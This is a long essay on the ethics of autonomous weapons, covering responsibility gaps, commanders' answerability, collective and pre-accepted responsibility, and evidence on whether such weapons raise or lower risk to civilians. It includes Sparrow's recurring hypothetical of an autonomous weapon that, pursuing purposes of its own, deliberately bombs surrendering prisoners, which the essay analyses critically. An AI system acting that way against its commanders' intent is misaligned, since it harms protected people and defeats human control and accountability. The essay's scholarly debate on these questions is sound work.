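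Sparrow doubts that requiring a human to approve each attack will let armies avoid the problem for long, since battles are becoming faster and enemies can jam radio links. Even with approval, it may be unclear who is responsible, because a fighter pilot may rely on a computer that has wrongly marked a target as hostile, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

In Sparrow's case, the machine that bombs the prisoners has purposes of its own. No existing weapon does, and Sparrow says that the weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) changes the case to one that armies are much more likely to face, in which a drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets.

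### Causing a death, answering for it and deserving blame

"Responsible" can mean several things. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and sinks it. The patrol boat is causally responsible, as a landslide is for burying a road. The navy may be legally responsible, because a law can make it pay compensation even if nobody did wrong. Morally, the commander who released the patrol boat has to explain why she thought the risk was worth taking, and perhaps apologise. Philosophers call this answerability. She deserves blame only if she acted wrongly and has no good excuse.

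Himmelreich shows how a person can be answerable without being to blame. In one example, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one of the rangers are killed. The head of the team must answer for the decision, even if it was the right one.

Sparrow's argument works only if "responsible" means the same thing in every premise. Having someone answerable for a death would satisfy most of what he says we owe the dead and their relatives. But a commander can answer for releasing a weapon even if she did not control its choice of target, so in this sense she is responsible. Sparrow excludes her because punishing her would be unfair, and this shows at most that she does not deserve blame.

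If the argument is about blame, the requirement is much harder to accept, because it would permit a weapon only if its wrongful killings were typically somebody's fault. An army could fail this test by becoming so careful that its only remaining mistakes were blameless.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes decisions that his commander doesn't control, but the child doesn't understand enough to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow says that when children fought in Angola and Liberia, nobody was in control, and civilians died without anyone being responsible. He expects intelligent weapons to fall between tools and moral agents in the same way.

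Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and forced them to fight. Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings these children committed. Kony wanted people to die, but his responsibility does not depend on this. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is responsible if he crashes, even if she hoped he would arrive safely.

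Simpson and Müller accept that children's actions can leave a gap in responsibility when no adult prompted them. In 1993, two ten-year-old English boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, no one was fully responsible for it. The case of an autonomous weapon is different because someone has always armed it and sent it out.

This reply is convincing when the weapon is unfit for its task, but less so when the weapon is reliable. Unlike a learner driver who passes his test, a weapon that passes its trials does not become responsible for what it does, and an officer who relies on good trials is not negligent. If the weapon then kills a farmer because of a rare fault, there may be nobody to blame, as Simpson and Müller accept.

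Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, denies that anything lies between a tool and a moral agent. If a weapon really makes decisions, he argues, it is responsible for them and has rights, or at least interests that we should consider. If it does not, the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible. Children are a counterexample, since they make real decisions without being fully responsible. Still, those people can be responsible even if the weapon does make decisions, just as an owner is responsible for letting loose a dog that decides to bite.

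Robillard also worries that talk of a responsibility gap will encourage designers and officers to think they are not responsible. This is a good reason to be careful with the term. However, he says both that all the responsibility returns to these people and that nobody is responsible for some genuine accidents. The second claim is more plausible, and as he points out, such accidents are not unique to autonomous weapons.

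### What a commander controls

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, and argues that commanders have enough of it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur whenever she gave a certain order in relevantly similar situations, and would not occur if she did not give it. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular truck. She controlled whether anyone in the region would face the risk of an attack by the drone, but not whether it would bomb that truck, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another or none.

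Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible for operating the machine. Unlike the killer, the commander may have had good intentions and good reasons, which affects whether she deserves blame, but she still has to answer for the risk.

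The commander can hardly claim that a mistake was unforeseeable, since everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people and her army will normally have tested this one. Himmelreich thinks the same reasoning covers a machine that kills prisoners on purpose, because any foreseeable chance of this was part of the risk she took. His account also answers Matthias's complaint about statistics. Although the error rate does not show who is responsible for a particular mistake, it does show how large a risk the commander is imposing, which is what she has to justify.

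Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who could have chosen not to use the weapon. A lieutenant whose orders leave her no choice is less responsible than the general who gave them. Himmelreich also leaves open when a commander deserves blame. If two officers release identical weapons in identical conditions and only one weapon kills a farmer, both officers took the same risk of killing someone. It seems unfair to blame one and praise the other, even though only one has a death to account for.

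### Responsibility shared across an army

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people on one mission in 200. An officer who sends it out once can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong. But a defence ministry that plans 1,000 missions should expect about five wrongful attacks, and the chance of none is below 1 per cent. The ministry therefore knows almost for certain that it will kill people wrongly, even though no officer expects to.

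It therefore makes sense to look beyond the commander. Miller thinks collective responsibility may help to close the gap. In his earlier work, he explains it as the joint responsibility of individuals who each contribute to a common end. For a weapon, these could include the engineers who trained it, the officials who bought it and the general who decided where to use it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke likewise argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

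Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. His model is the American navy, where a captain loses her command if her ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep, because her job includes building a crew that acts responsibly without her. Filler adds that software can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it rejected, which investigators rarely get from a frightened soldier. But he warns that accountability still requires a person who has to answer for what happened.

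The navy's practice shows that an institution can always designate someone to be responsible, but not that this person is always to blame. Losing a command is also a much lighter penalty than a conviction for a war crime. When responsibility is shared, as Filler describes, senior leaders can plead that they knew too little, so that accountability falls on their juniors. Shared responsibility is more useful if each person has a definite task to answer for. For example, the head of testing might have to defend the estimated error rate, and the general might have to defend the decision to use the weapon near a town.

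### Whether blameless deaths are a special problem

People also kill the wrong person in war without being at fault. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint may shoot a driver who keeps coming despite every warning and seems about to ram the barrier, and then learn that the brakes had failed. Nobody proposes banning checkpoints on the grounds that such deaths are possible. Sparrow can reply that deaths for which nobody is to blame are exceptions among soldiers' mistakes, but would be normal with the autonomous weapons he describes.

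The proportion of wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame probably should not decide whether autonomous weapons are justified. Suppose that infantry would wrongly kill 50 civilians in a campaign, 40 through recklessness or malice and ten by blameless mistake, while autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 20, all by blameless mistake. Using the autonomous weapons would double the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame, but 30 fewer civilians would be wrongly killed. The civilians would have little reason to prefer the infantry just because most of their killers would deserve punishment. Punishment might deter later crimes, but it would have to prevent many deaths to make up the difference.

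The philosopher Peter Königs reaches a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence in general. In "Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he accepts that gaps may occur but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them". To the worry that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it, he replies that a gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. A careless manufacturer, programmer or operator is still to blame, so all three still have a reason to take care.

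Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that Königs contradicts himself. Champagne argues that an absence of responsibility is not a "gap" unless it is a problem, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity. Königs had anticipated this, and says that if the word is defined in that way, there are no responsibility gaps at all. Champagne would count this as progress, but the real disagreement is over whether it is bad that nobody is to blame for a death, and a definition cannot settle that.

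Champagne's more substantial objection is that if a machine is truly autonomous, nobody can trace a harmful choice back to its manufacturer, so there is no basis for calling the manufacturer negligent. He rejects Huzeyfe Demirtas's comparison with a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution and shoots an arrow that kills the wrong person. He prefers a comparison with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that decide for themselves where to go. He asks whether we could hold a police officer responsible for the direction one of them took.

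We probably could not, but we could certainly blame the officer for firing such a gun in a crowded street. The film's hero throws the revolver away, and Champagne suggests that we might do the same with autonomous machines. This fits Königs's view better than Champagne admits, because releasing a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict may itself be careless. Champagne is right that pressure on companies has to begin before release, because after the harm it may be hard to prove which of their decisions led to it.

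### Accepting responsibility in advance

An earlier article, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015), proposes to fill the gap by agreement. A person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did, even if nothing else connected her to it, in return for the prestige of her office. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can also take responsibility after the harm.

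The proposal has practical advantages. Relatives would know whom to ask, and a general who had signed such an agreement would have strong reason to insist on thorough tests. Her consent also weakens Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to punish a commander for a machine's choices.

A general who agrees to take responsibility for an autonomous weapon does not deserve blame if she does everything properly and it still kills a farmer. Her consent can give her duties to explain, apologise and compensate, just as a woman who guarantees her brother's loan has to pay if he defaults, even though she hasn't defaulted herself. But consent cannot transfer guilt. If the same woman offered to serve her brother's prison sentence for murder, a decent court would refuse, because the offer would not make her a murderer. If the general neglects one of her own duties, such as checking the test results,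 she deserves blame for that neglect.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), want people to accept responsibility as a judgement on their own moral character, not just as a formality. The designers and users of an unpredictable weapon would have to take what the paper calls a moral gambit, hoping that the weapon will do nothing terrible and accepting that they will be responsible if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard think this gambit is permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons, but not for lethal ones.

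They are right that a willingness to take responsibility does not make a lethal weapon permissible. A gambler's readiness to pay for her losses may entitle her to stake her own money, but not other people's lives. Their objection is strongest against a weapon so unpredictable that nobody can say how likely it is to kill the wrong people. If tests show that the danger is small, and using the weapon is fair to the people it endangers, the officer has a justification that does not depend on her readiness to suffer for a mistake.

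### How often people answer for wrongful killings now

Armies rarely hold anyone to account, even when humans choose the targets. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew's coordinates were for an open field, so they looked for a building that matched the description of their target and fired on the wrong one. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments, but none faced criminal charges. The Pentagon punished nobody for a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

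Two collections of American records suggest that these cases are not unusual. The New York Times's "Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes" (2021) draws on the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The New Yorker's "The War Crimes That the Military Buried" (2024) covers 781 possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan that the American military investigated. Investigators found probable cause to suspect a crime or an unjustified use of force in 151 of them. Courts-martial and other authorities convicted fewer than a quarter of the alleged perpetrators in those 151 cases.

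Neither set of figures measures how often people are held responsible for wrongful killings. The air war records include reports the military rejected and deaths that may have been nobody's fault. The 781 investigations include assaults and other crimes besides killing, and leave out anything the military never investigated.

The figures don't refute Sparrow, who requires only that it be possible to hold someone responsible. But they matter to anyone who opposes autonomous weapons in the belief that human decisions keep armies accountable. Relatives often get no answer when they ask who was responsible for a death, even though a human chose the target. An army that investigated every wrongful killing by its autonomous weapons and published the results would be more accountable than armies often are now.

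### A ban or a duty to assign responsibility

Sparrow's argument does little to support a ban on the autonomous weapons that armies have now. At most, it rules out a machine with purposes of its own. Even then, the officer who released the machine would be accountable for releasing it, and she would deserve blame if it was likely to massacre prisoners. The danger to the prisoners is a better reason not to release it than the difficulty of finding someone to punish afterwards.

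The argument does support a duty to assign responsibility before using an autonomous weapon. An army should decide who answers for the weapon's design, its testing and each decision to release it. These people need enough information to judge the risk and enough authority to refuse, since otherwise they would just be scapegoats. The army should also compensate victims' families without making them prove that anyone was at fault.

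This duty would keep some weapons out of use. If engineers cannot say how a weapon will behave in a crowded town, no officer can honestly explain why the risk there was acceptable. Filler thinks a commander must not use a weapon where she cannot reliably understand it, and that a simpler weapon may then be better than a more advanced one. But he does not think choosing the method she understands best is enough to avoid guilt. If she knows it will kill more civilians than a well-tested and tightly limited autonomous weapon, she has to answer for those deaths too.

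## Whether autonomous weapons lower the risk to civilians

An officer who justifies releasing an autonomous weapon by saying it poses little risk needs to know how small that risk is. Applying Simpson and Müller's fairness conditions requires a comparison, because they permit such a weapon only if civilians' risk of unjust death is lower from a force that uses it (r2) than from an all-human force (r1). Nobody has published reliable figures for both risks in the same campaign, so people argue from what they know about soldiers and sensors, and from a handful of incidents.

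### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects machines to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when it is unclear who is in front of it. It feels no fear or anger, may carry sensors that see through walls, and can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and that its presence might deter some.

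He also thinks machines can avoid the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to their existing beliefs. His example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members became convinced it was descending towards them.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by a US Army mental health team. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Arkin adds that 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and that 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines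 did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

These answers are alarming, but they don't give us r1, because none of the figures is a rate of wrongful killing. A unit that breaks down many doors may not shoot anyone. The survey shows that soldiers could behave better, but it doesn't show that a machine would.

Soldiers may also improve with training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a course of 60 to 90 minutes in which officers discussed film scenes with their troops in Iraq. Before the course, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers from one brigade reported damaging property unnecessarily. Afterwards, 5.0 per cent of 421 did, and the proportion willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no control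 group, and heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a drop in fighting could explain part of the change. Even so, an army that can lower r1 with so short a course should compare its machines with trained soldiers.

Some of Arkin's safeguards would also work with a human pilot. His design withholds fire unless an attack satisfies preloaded rules. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* claims that a drone built this way would not have attacked the hospital in Kunduz, because it would have held the coordinates of protected sites. But the American crew took off without their list of such sites, and a drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked it too. If somebody had loaded the list, similar software could have warned the crew or locked their guns.

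### Telling fighters from civilians

In *Killing Made Easy*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey replies to Arkin that a machine's lack of anger does little to protect civilians if the machine cannot recognise them. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer then needs a definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only negatively, as anyone outside certain categories of fighter. Sharkey thought that a robot's sensors might detect that something was human, or at least an animal, but not much else. He imagines a robot killing a little girl who offers it her ice cream.

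Noel Sharkey was writing just before neural networks transformed image recognition. These networks learn from examples instead of a written definition, and can often pick out a rifle or a uniform. His better argument is that a camera cannot show intent. Insurgents seldom wear uniforms, so an observer has to infer people's intentions from their actions. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. A machine that recognised every rifle would still misjudge the children. He accepts that the problem might be no worse than in ordinary bombardment if all enemy fighters wore clearly marked uniforms.

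The number of civilians in an area matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose a weapon correctly classifies 95 per cent of both fighters and civilians. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would mark 95 fighters and 495 civilians for attack, so about five in six of its targets would be civilians. On a stretch of front with 100 fighters and ten civilians, the same software would mark one civilian for every 190 fighters. To match that ratio in the town, it could misclassify only about one civilian in 20,000.

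Better aim does not by itself make an attack proportionate. In *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) criticise both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons for confusing precision, a property of a weapon, with proportionality, which depends on the circumstances. A missile that always lands within a metre of its target may still do excessive harm to civilians if the target is standing in a bread queue.

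### Mistakes in the air and at sea

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons longest where there are few civilians to hit. T. X. Hammes, writing for the Atlantic Council, points to American Quickstrike sea mines, which use onboard sensors to select ships, and says that more than ten countries operate the Harpy. He thinks it fair to assume that smart mines are less likely to hurt non-combatants than mines that do not distinguish between targets. The assumption is reasonable, but he offers no count of what such mines have hit, and a fishing boat may stray into a mined strait.

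The best-documented failures are those of the American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war of 2003. Besides shooting down the British Tornado, they shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Of the eleven targets that American Patriots engaged in that campaign, nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 per cent, but with so few engagements the true rate could also be 5 or 40 per cent.

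The Patriot had different degrees of autonomy in the two shoot-downs. The crew approved the attack on the Tornado, so a human was in the loop. In the other case, Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018), the officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired by itself. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published Army psychologist John Hawley's study of the Patriot, attributes the shoot-downs to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

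No civilians died in either incident, so neither is direct evidence about r1 or r2. They do show that wrongful deaths can occur even when there are no civilians in the sky. They also complicate the lesson of the *Vincennes*, where the crew went wrong by disregarding correct information from their computer, because the crew who fired at the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong.

### Drones in Ukraine and Libya

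Many of the drones in Ukraine that people call autonomous leave the choice of target to a person. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar describes drones whose software takes over the last part of the flight after an operator has picked the target, because jamming often cuts the radio link. She reports that this raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These rates measure how often drones hit the chosen target, not whether the target was legitimate.

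The Russian V2U drone is more likely to be an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. But the agency was describing its enemy's equipment, and it gave no count of civilian victims. The attack on the Zaporizhzhia gas station killed civilians, but even if software chose the target, nobody can work out from one attack how often such drones kill civilians without knowing how many others flew.

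Outside Ukraine, the most cited case is from Libya. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link, were among the weapons used to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

Investigators have counted civilian casualties from drones, but not by how autonomous the drones were. UN human rights monitors reported in June 2025 that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 since February 2022. Such drones typically have cameras that let an operator see the victim. A separate UN commission concluded that Russian operators in the Kherson region had attacked civilians deliberately. This finding weakens the case for expecting human operators to show mercy. It also limits Arkin's argument, which is about soldiers' lapses,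 because a commander who wants civilians dead can use autonomous weapons to kill them too.

### Why reliability depends on the user

In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that we should judge a weapon's reliability only in relation to what it is for and who is using it. A marine who knows how to keep sand out of his rifle may get better results in a desert than a novice gets on a range. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the strongest radio source it detects. If it destroys a civilian transmitter, it has worked as expected, and Wood blames whoever fired it near civilian transmitters. He would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using other weapons, rather than a machine with a soldier.

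Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, applied similar reasoning to the Patriot in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Almost all aircraft over Iraq were American or British, so a system that could not tell a missile from an aeroplane needed much stricter rules for firing. The same system might have been acceptable in a war against an enemy with a large air force.

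Wood's view is right, but a manufacturer could abuse it by calling every failure misuse. If tired conscripts will predictably release a weapon in the wrong place, the people they kill should be counted in r2. A good record with expert crews is also weak evidence of what will happen when the army sells the weapon to a militia.

### Who has to prove what

In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, the philosopher Maciej Zając argues that the burden of proof depends on the objection. People who want to use a particular autonomous weapon have to show, through rigorous tests in realistic conditions, that it can comply with the law of war. Zając suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail. But a single counterexample refutes the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. He offers an autonomous fighter aircraft that attacks only inside airspace closed to civilian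 traffic, where the crew of an enemy aircraft can surrender only by bailing out.

Zając puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban when their objections do not concern the law of war. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and a country such as Ukraine or Taiwan takes a serious risk if it gives up a powerful weapon. He therefore thinks opponents must appeal to values as widely accepted as national defence, and dignity does not meet that standard.

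An autonomous weapon might comply with the law and still put civilians at greater risk than soldiers would, since the law permits some incidental deaths. The army should have to show that the weapon lowers the risk, because it imposes that risk and holds most of the evidence. If the evidence is unclear, the army's duty to its own citizens does not entitle it to assume that the weapon is safer for other civilians.

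### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 was partly about this burden. The Pentagon wanted to use the models of Anthropic, an American AI company, for any lawful purpose. In a statement of 26 February, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist.

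This objection depends on how reliable the weapons are. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. That offer is inconsistent with the view that a human must decide on every killing.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions, and it insisted on access for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic kept refusing, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

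Parnell addressed who should decide, and did not rebut Amodei's claim about reliability. The promise to use the models lawfully does not rebut it either, because American policy allows autonomous weapons that officials have reviewed and approved. However, Amodei offered a supplier's judgement without a measured error rate. That judgement was also about general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on the narrower software that lets a Harpy recognise a radar.

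### More attacks can mean more deaths

Even an accurate error rate would not show whether civilians are safer, because the number of attacks may also change. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks with piloted drones, and 2 per cent of them wrongly kill a civilian. Autonomous weapons lower that rate to 1 per cent, but because they are cheap and need few operators, the army now carries out 3,000 attacks. Expected wrongful deaths rise from 20 to 30.

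The number of attacks is likely to increase, since the ability to attack more often is a large part of the weapons' appeal. Hammes argues that autonomy is the only practical way to use thousands of drones at once, and Noel Sharkey notes that the American forces wanted one soldier to be able to start a large attack by many robots. But the number could also fall, since Bondar reports that with better guidance one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Extra attacks may also end a campaign sooner. The comparison between r1 and r2 should therefore cover everything an army does to achieve a given aim, including attacks it would not have tried with soldiers.

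### Whether cheaper war means more war

Autonomous weapons could also affect how many wars there are. Noel Sharkey fears that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers die. Suppose the weapons cut the risk to civilians in each war by 30 per cent but made wars 50 per cent more frequent. The overall risk to civilians would then rise by 5 per cent.

Blanchard and Taddeo doubt that anyone can make this calculation for real wars, because each war affects how long and severe the next one is. They also point out that leaders still have a duty to treat war as a last resort, however tempting it becomes. Both points are sound, but neither protects civilians if leaders give in to the temptation. Blanchard and Taddeo accept that this worry is pressing.

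Wood (2022) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* that the prospect of casualties is seldom what prevents war. The United States could conquer the Bahamas without losing a soldier, but political, economic and moral considerations are enough to stop it. Heavy losses have not stopped Russia from fighting in Ukraine. Wood adds that rejecting whatever makes war less deadly for our own side would mean rejecting body armour and field hospitals too.

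Wood also thinks some wars ought to be more likely. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. The United States and the United Nations failed to stop them, which Wood blames on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before. Machines could have been sent with less political risk.

The Rwandan case weakens Wood's other argument. If nineteen deaths were enough to deter the United States from a rescue, then casualties restrain some governments, and may restrain them from unjust wars as well. Wood's examples are a state that needs no restraint and one that ignores it, but many governments fall in between. Autonomous weapons also would not suit every rescue. In Rwanda the killers were often civilians with machetes, living among their victims, and software would have had great trouble telling killers from victims.

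Wood's most interesting reply is that autonomous weapons can be an alternative to going to war. NATO countries have sent Ukraine weapons but not troops, because they fear escalation. Wood suggests adding autonomous versions of equipment the Ukrainians already knew, such as the NLAW anti-tank missile, which takes less than a day to learn. A victim of aggression with too few soldiers could then hold part of its front with machines, while its allies stayed out of the fighting.

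This is a good reason to supply such weapons, particularly those that attack only armour or aircraft. However, allies can already help by sending ordinary arms, so the only added benefit of autonomy is the operators it saves. Wood's own account of reliability also implies that the donor's trials do not show how safely another army will use the weapon under pressure. The donor has to find this out before sending anything more complicated than a missile.

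### What would settle the question

To find out whether r2 is below r1, investigators would need to count all the attacks an army made with each kind of weapon, not just those that went wrong. For each attack, they would need the place, the intended target, whether a human was in, on or out of the loop, and who died. They should compare attacks with similar aims in similar surroundings, since a weapon used only in empty country will look safer than infantry in a town. They should also report results separately for groups that the software tends to misidentify, such as men who drive pick-ups.

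If piloted drones wrongly killed civilians in 2 per cent of attacks and autonomous weapons in 1 per cent, investigators would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Before letting the software kill anyone, an army could run it on film from piloted missions and check whom it would have attacked. This test would not show how enemies would try to deceive the weapon, or how many more attacks commanders would order once they had it.

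Comparing autonomous weapons with human pilots would also require an accurate count of the civilians each kills. For "The Uncounted" (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The comparison would be worthless if an army counted the deaths caused by one on the ground and those caused by the other from the air.
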